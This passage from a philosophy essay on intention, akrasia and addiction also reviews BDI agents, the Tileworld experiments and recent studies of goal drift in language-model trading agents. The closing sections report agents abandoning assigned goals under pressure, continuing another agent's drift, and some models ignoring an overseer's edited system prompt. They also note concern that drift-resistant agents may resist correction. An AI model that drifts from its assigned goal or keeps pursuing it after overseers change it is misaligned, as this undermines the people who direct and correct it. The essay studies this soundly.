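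These trials give only indirect evidence about the power of intentions. Once Ann's savings are out of reach, she keeps them whether or not her resolution would have held. But she first had to form the intention to lock them away, and acting on it limited what a later desire could do.

### Wanting without liking

Addiction is the hardest case for an optimist because the contrary desire can be so strong and lasting. The desire may also be of an unusual kind. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued since the 1980s that the brain produces wanting and liking in different ways. In experiments that he and Terry Robinson reviewed in 1998, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food and would have starved. But they licked their lips as much as ever when researchers put sugar in their mouths. In other experiments, animals with raised dopamine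 worked harder for a reward but didn't seem to enjoy it more.

Berridge calls the kind of wanting that depends on dopamine *incentive salience*. It makes a reward, or a cue that predicts one, catch an animal's attention and attract it. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a metal lever signalled a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it. Past enjoyment can't explain this attraction, because the rats had always found the water disgusting.

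According to Berridge and Terry Robinson's theory, repeated use of addictive drugs makes the dopamine system overreact to drugs and anything associated with them, sometimes for years. Richard Holton and Berridge applied this to the will in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013). An addict who passes the street where he used to buy heroin may want it intensely, even if he no longer enjoys it, thinks it is ruining him and has decided to quit. Most desires weaken when people learn that they won't like what they want, but this kind is largely unaffected by such knowledge.

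This helps the pessimist, because it describes a desire that neither good planning nor good judgement can be expected to remove. It also separates addiction from many of the cases philosophers discuss. After one beer, Ann may come to think a second would be best, and Holton's defence of not reconsidering is designed for that danger. But the addict on the street may buy heroin without ever changing his mind about it. He is then akratic, and it isn't clear how refusing to reconsider would have protected him.

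But judgement may often shift as well. In a discussion on The Brains Blog, Neil Levy (not the Levy who wrote about the toxin puzzle) also starts from the way drugs disturb the dopamine system, but argues that weakness of will is a change of judgement. Both can happen to the same person. Someone whose craving keeps returning has many chances to talk himself into an exception, as Hinchman's addict does when he decides to use drugs just one more time.

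Most of the evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately is from animals, and rats can't report what they intend. The comparison with plans therefore depends largely on what addicted people say about themselves, often while trying to explain a relapse. A man who says he never stopped intending to quit may be right, or he may have given up that intention for an afternoon and taken it up again in the evening.

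### Responding to incentives and quitting

Holton and Berridge think that cravings make self-control very difficult but not impossible, so addicts are not simply compelled. There is good evidence that many addicted people can stop when they have a reason to. Higgins, Budney and colleagues (1994) treated 40 people for cocaine dependence in *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*. Half of them also earned vouchers for goods whenever a urine test showed no cocaine. The vouchers increased in value with each consecutive clean test, and a patient who stayed off cocaine could earn nearly $1,000 in 12 weeks. The voucher group went nearly 12 weeks in a row without cocaine on average, compared with 6 weeks for the other half. Even rewards of this size could not have had that effect if every craving were irresistible.

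The vouchers gave patients another desire to set against the drug. If that desire was stronger, the patients did what they most wanted, so the result doesn't yet show intention overcoming desire. Intention has a clearer role in a study of smokers who were cutting down. Jekauc and colleagues report that how much people smoked on a given day was closely linked both to how strongly they craved cigarettes and to how firmly they intended to smoke less. But the smokers rated both themselves, and a bad day could have raised the craving, weakened the intention and led to the smoking, without either the craving or the intention causing it.

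Most people who become addicted eventually stop. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used a large American survey to estimate the share of people who would recover from dependence at some point in their lives, and found 84 per cent for nicotine, 91 per cent for alcohol and 99 per cent for cocaine. These estimates are probably too high, because such surveys miss people who have died or are living on the street. Recovery can also be slow. Half of those dependent on cocaine had stopped within about 5 years, but for nicotine it took about 26. During those years, many smokers must have intended to quit and failed repeatedly, and someone who counted only those failures would conclude that they could never quit.

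The people in Würzburg rated their desires for tobacco and alcohol as weaker, on average, than their other desires, perhaps because few of them were addicted to alcohol and a smoker who can light up whenever she likes seldom has to wait long enough to develop a strong craving. A person who was trying to quit would probably have given higher ratings.

American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam recovered at an unusually high rate. Lee Robins followed them after they returned and reported in *Vietnam Veterans' Rapid Recovery from Heroin Addiction* (1993) that only about 5 per cent of the addicted men were addicted again within a year of coming home, and about 12 per cent within three years. At home they were far from the cheap heroin, and from the places and people they associated with it. If cues trigger the craving, as Holton and Berridge believe, leaving those cues behind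 should have helped a great deal, and many of these men would have given up heroin without often having to hold a resolution against a strong desire for it.

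## Evidence from artificial agents built with goals and commitments

A programmer can write an intention into an artificial agent as a separate part, set how firmly the agent keeps it, and run the same situation thousands of times, whereas psychologists have to infer a person's intentions from what she says and does. Computer scientists have built such agents since the 1980s, and many have drawn on Bratman's theory.

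### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design using the example of air traffic control. A program that schedules landings needs up-to-date information about aircraft, runways and wind, which they call its beliefs. It also needs a record of its objectives, which they call its desires. These objectives can conflict. For example, the program may be unable to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while using the runway as fully as possible.

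Beliefs and desires would be enough if the program could find the best schedule instantly, but the wind may shift while it is calculating or after it has begun to carry out the result. Under decision theory, the program would recalculate after every change, which takes time while the aircraft keep flying. An ordinary computer program, by contrast, runs to the end even if its schedule has become useless. Rao and Georgeff therefore add a third part, called intentions, which stores the program's chosen course of action so that it can keep to that course and reconsider only occasionally.

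The program then repeats a cycle. Versions differ, but if we include the filter that Bratman proposed in 1988 with David Israel and the computer scientist Martha Pollack, it goes roughly like this:

1. The program updates its beliefs with whatever has just happened, such as a new wind reading.
2. It generates options, usually by searching a library of ready-made plans for those that fit the situation.
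3. It filters out options that conflict with its current intentions, unless one is important enough to override the filter.
4. It compares the remaining options and commits to one by adding it to its intentions.
5. It carries out the next step of what it intends.
6. It drops any intention that it has achieved or now believes impossible, and decides whether to reconsider the others.

Rao and Georgeff describe a system of this kind, OASIS, which was then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and several more for jobs such as modelling the wind. The agent responsible for the landing order kept to its chosen schedule until every aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed, it didn't make a new schedule as long as all the aircraft could still meet their landing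 times.

OASIS is a working example of intentions and desires fitting together in one agent, which gives optimists some encouragement. But they fit together because the program's design leaves out temptation. Once the filter has removed an option, the desire for it no longer affects what the program does, whereas Ann's desire for a second beer still affects her after she has decided against it.

### Kinds of commitment

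How firmly a program keeps an intention depends on the conditions for dropping it. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) sets out such conditions in a formal logic. They call a commitment *fanatical* if the agent keeps its goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. With a *relativised* commitment, the agent may also drop the goal when it believes that some other specified condition holds.

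Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguish three kinds of commitment by how long the agent keeps an intention:

- *Blind* commitment lasts until the agent believes it has succeeded.
- *Single-minded* commitment lasts until the agent believes it has succeeded or stops believing that success is possible.
- *Open-minded* commitment lasts until the agent believes it has succeeded or no longer has the intended result as a goal.

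Suppose Ann intends to return her library book and the library burns down. If she were blindly committed, she would keep trying to return it, whereas a single-minded Ann would give up. If the library were still standing but she stopped caring whether it got its book back, a single-minded Ann would still return it and an open-minded Ann would not.

Single-minded commitment would therefore protect Ann's dinner plan from temptation, but also from good reasons to drop it. Open-minded commitment is less vulnerable to temptation than it sounds, because a goal in this logic is a desire that the agent has chosen to pursue, so a passing wish for a second beer doesn't replace Ann's goal of reading. But if the beer does change her goal, even for ten minutes, she may drop her intention. Bratman and Holton need to distinguish a temporary change of goal from a considered one, and the three definitions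 don't. Rao and Georgeff don't claim that their list is complete, and they mention mixed strategies, such as being open-minded about ends and single-minded about means.

They also prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. The proof assumes that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can give up an intention only by coming to believe that it has succeeded, so it must eventually believe this. The result follows from how they define the agent, and gives no reason to expect that a real program would succeed.

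Cohen and Levesque's logic defines intention in terms of an agent's beliefs and goals over time, much as a reductionist would, while Rao and Georgeff's makes it a separate attitude. Rao and Georgeff can still match the kinds of commitment in the two logics. If an agent's beliefs are true, Cohen and Levesque's fanatical commitment corresponds to being single-minded, and their relativised commitment to being open-minded about both means and ends. Someone who saw only how long an agent kept its intentions couldn't tell which definition its designer had used. Sinhababu and Bratman face a similar problem when they argue about people, because how long someone keeps an intention doesn't show whether it is a separate attitude.

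Rao and Georgeff do have one argument for separating intention from belief. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain it will hurt without intending the pain. Their logic allows for this. They object that Cohen and Levesque's logic makes an agent adopt as goals things she merely believes are inevitable.

### Bold and cautious agents

Logic can define these kinds of commitment but can't show which works best. To find out, researchers used the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent carries tiles to holes and avoids obstacles. Objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets. *Introducing the Tileworld* put forward the hypothesis that the best strategy for controlling an agent's reasoning depends largely on its environment.

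Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how quickly a simplified Tileworld changed and measured the share of the available score each agent earned. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed quickly, because they abandoned hopeless plans and took advantage of new opportunities.

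Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a larger experiment in a more complicated Tileworld. Her agents had more to deliberate about because they also had to watch their fuel and earned more points for filling a hole with tiles of the right shape. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination, or nearly 8,000 in all. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, while the least committed stopped to assess every change it detected.

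The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change. For some of these rates, the table gives Pollack's *t*-statistic, which compares the difference between the two agents' average scores with the variation expected by chance. Chance alone would rarely produce a value above about 2.

| Rate of change | *t*-statistic for the advantage of commitment |
|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.1 |
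| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.7 |

Commitment helped most when the world changed at a moderate rate. In a slow world, the agent has few new options to ignore and plenty of time to think about them. As the world speeds up, new options arrive more often and the agent has less time to think about them, so ignoring them helps more. But in a very fast world, the agent completes few tasks whatever it does, and missing a good opportunity matters more.

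Pollack described the advantage as "not enormous", and found that beyond a certain point further commitment made no difference. Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, she found no rate of change at which the least committed agent performed best. This may be because her agents had more to deliberate about, which would make constant reconsideration slower.

### Bratman's conjecture about artificial planners

On Bratman's view, a person's habits of keeping plans don't apply when she obviously should think again. In 1992, he conjectured that the designer of an artificial planner could leave out this exception, because the designer can build in whichever general strategy works best in the long run. If the program then sometimes continues with a plan despite an overwhelming case for stopping, it doesn't have to justify this to itself, as a reflective person would. Bratman added that the best strategy might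 include the exception anyway, but only if it improved the results.

The Tileworld experiments show that this way of designing a planner is practical, since researchers can compare strategies by their long-run scores. A fairly strict strategy often does well in these experiments. But Kinny and Georgeff's results count against building the same strict strategy into every agent, because a bold agent can score lower than a cautious one when its world changes quickly.

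These experiments don't test the distinctive part of the conjecture. Commitment helped agents in the Tileworld because reconsidering takes time. Bratman's view of people explains this equally well, since it also takes the burden of reconsidering into account. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to compare two otherwise equally strict agents, only one of which makes an exception for obvious cases. The agent with the exception would probably do better in the Tileworld because, for example, it would gain nothing by finishing a trip to a hole that had vanished.

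The stricter agent should have an advantage mainly when others respond to how it makes decisions. Gauthier's farmer gets help only if his neighbour can tell that he will return the help, and the billionaire pays only someone who intends to drink the toxin. Nobody in the Tileworld rewards an agent for being committed to its plans. The experiments also involved no people, so they can't show that strictness suits artificial planners better than it suits us.

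### Goal drift in language-model agents

Some researchers still develop BDI tools, but many recent agents use *language models*, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a text. Developers connect the model to tools, such as a program for buying shares, and give it a goal in a *system prompt*, an opening instruction that should normally outrank later messages. The agent's goal is a few sentences in a growing record of messages and actions, and its next action depends on the whole record. It has no separate, programmer-written store of desires and intentions.

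This raises the question of whether the goal will keep controlling what the agent does as the record grows. Researchers call the tendency to depart from an assigned goal *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with a simulated investment firm. Each agent managed a portfolio with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in it. The researchers divided the stocks so that buying for one goal meant neglecting the other.

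Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, news of competitors' success and distracting technical questions. None of these messages included an instruction to change its goal. Arike and colleagues compared its investments with those it made without pressure. If 80 per cent of the budget went into the right stocks without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the drift score was 0.2. They tested four models from 2024 and ran each test 20 times.

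When the system prompt only stated the goal, the profit-maximising agents had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93, and the emission-minimising agents had scores of 0.25 to 0.37. Agents drifted in both directions, so a built-in bias towards one goal can't fully explain the drift, though it may explain why the profit goal was harder to keep. Every model drifted less when the prompt called the goal its "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest version of the test.

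In another version, the prompt told the agent to pursue one goal temporarily as a step towards the other, such as making profits until the fund reached a certain size and then reducing emissions. The agent had to notice for itself when to switch. Agents drifted more if they had spent longer on the temporary goal. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents become more likely to copy patterns in the record as it gets longer. A person who keeps working on a project after it has served its purpose may have grown attached to it, but an agent could do the same just by repeating its earlier actions.

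In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave the trading task to newer models and ran each test ten times. Under the same kinds of pressure, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters with almost no drift. GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, drifted substantially.

The newer models did less well when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o-mini had moved away from the profit goal, and had them continue it for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although they had kept to the goal when they started from the beginning. Models that write out some reasoning before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

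In a harder test, GPT-4o-mini pursued a temporary goal of low emissions for 32 quarters, then traded for ten more in which it should have switched to profits. Of the models that took over from it, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. They may simply have misunderstood what their budget included, although their behavior looks like akrasia. After taking over in the simpler trading test, GPT-5-mini kept to its goal much better if the prompt said explicitly that its budget included stocks it already held.

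Agents can also keep a goal for too long. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profits for 15 quarters, then edited the system prompt to call for low emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, though the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched. The researchers didn't announce the change in a new message, so the models that kept pursuing profits may not have registered it.

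When several agents divide up a task, each can start to focus too narrowly on its own part. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks the others' answers and accepts only those that are beyond doubt. Each rejection may be reasonable on its own, like each of Schwenkler's coffee breaks, but the team may never finish its task.

The trading experiments are small, and developers have released more capable models since, so the scores are a poor guide to how the best current agents behave. The scores are better evidence that success in one test doesn't guarantee success in another, since several models that resisted 30 quarters of pressure later continued another agent's mistakes.

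### Whether these agents intend or desire anything

Arike and colleagues base their method on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can often predict a complex system by treating it as a rational agent with goals and desires. They make no claim about what happens inside the models. Someone who thinks that having an intention is just being predictable in this way could say that an agent that steadily reduces emissions intends to reduce them.

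Others will ask whether the agent has a state that functions as an intention. On Bratman's account, an intention controls conduct, filters options and resists reconsideration. The stored plan in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program does all three, so it comes fairly close to being an intention. A critic can reply that nothing matters to the program, and that calling part of its memory "intentions" doesn't change this. Language-model agents are harder to classify. They can write partial plans and fill them in, but if an unrelated email can change what an agent does next, it is unclear whether its written plan settles what it will do.

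It is even less clear whether these agents have desires. An email in favour of profits may change which stocks a model buys without making it want profits the way an empty glass makes Ann want another beer.

The drift scores record only where the money went, so they don't depend on whether the models have desires. For the same reason, they are limited as evidence about intention and desire. They measure how well an assigned goal keeps its influence when other influences compete with it. If the models have no desires, nothing in these experiments corresponds to Ann's resistance at the dinner table.

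### Who may reopen a plan

An agent that holds its goal too firmly may go on pursuing it after the people in charge have changed their minds, as two models did when Menon and colleagues edited the prompt. If it holds the goal too loosely, it may pick up a different one from a persuasive email or another agent's record. Evaluators therefore need to test whether an agent keeps its goal under pressure and whether it gives the goal up when it should. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction, which would make them more dangerous if their goals were harmful.

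An agent's firmness should depend on who is asking for the change. In one of Menon and colleagues' tests, the system prompt set profit as the goal, and the user then asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. Qwen3-235B stuck to the system prompt better than the Gemini and Claude models did, although it had drifted badly in other tests. An agent can therefore follow the right authority when two instructions openly conflict and still drift when nobody has given it a conflicting instruction.

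Whether an agent is wrong to follow the user depends on who has the authority to change the goal. A bank might let any employee stop an agent's plan but allow only a few to replace it. Someone has to decide this before the agent starts work. The BDI design makes the decision easier to enforce, because the programmer writes down when the program should drop an intention, and others can inspect those conditions. Developers of language-model agents could similarly store the approved goal, and a list of who may change it, in separate software that checks the agent's actions. When one agent takes over from another, developers could also give the new agent a fresh statement of the goal and a short summary of the work so far, instead of the whole record. The trading experiments didn't test either measure, but the drift that models inherited is a good reason to try the second.

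But whether an agent should keep to an assigned goal depends on the goal. Menon and colleagues also ran tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first and critically ill patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step. Most people would want the agent to move a dying uninsured patient ahead of an insured one with a minor complaint, but doing so would raise its drift score. A regulator who required only low drift scores would be making agents obey whoever wrote the prompt, and so would also need to hold that person responsible for the goal.
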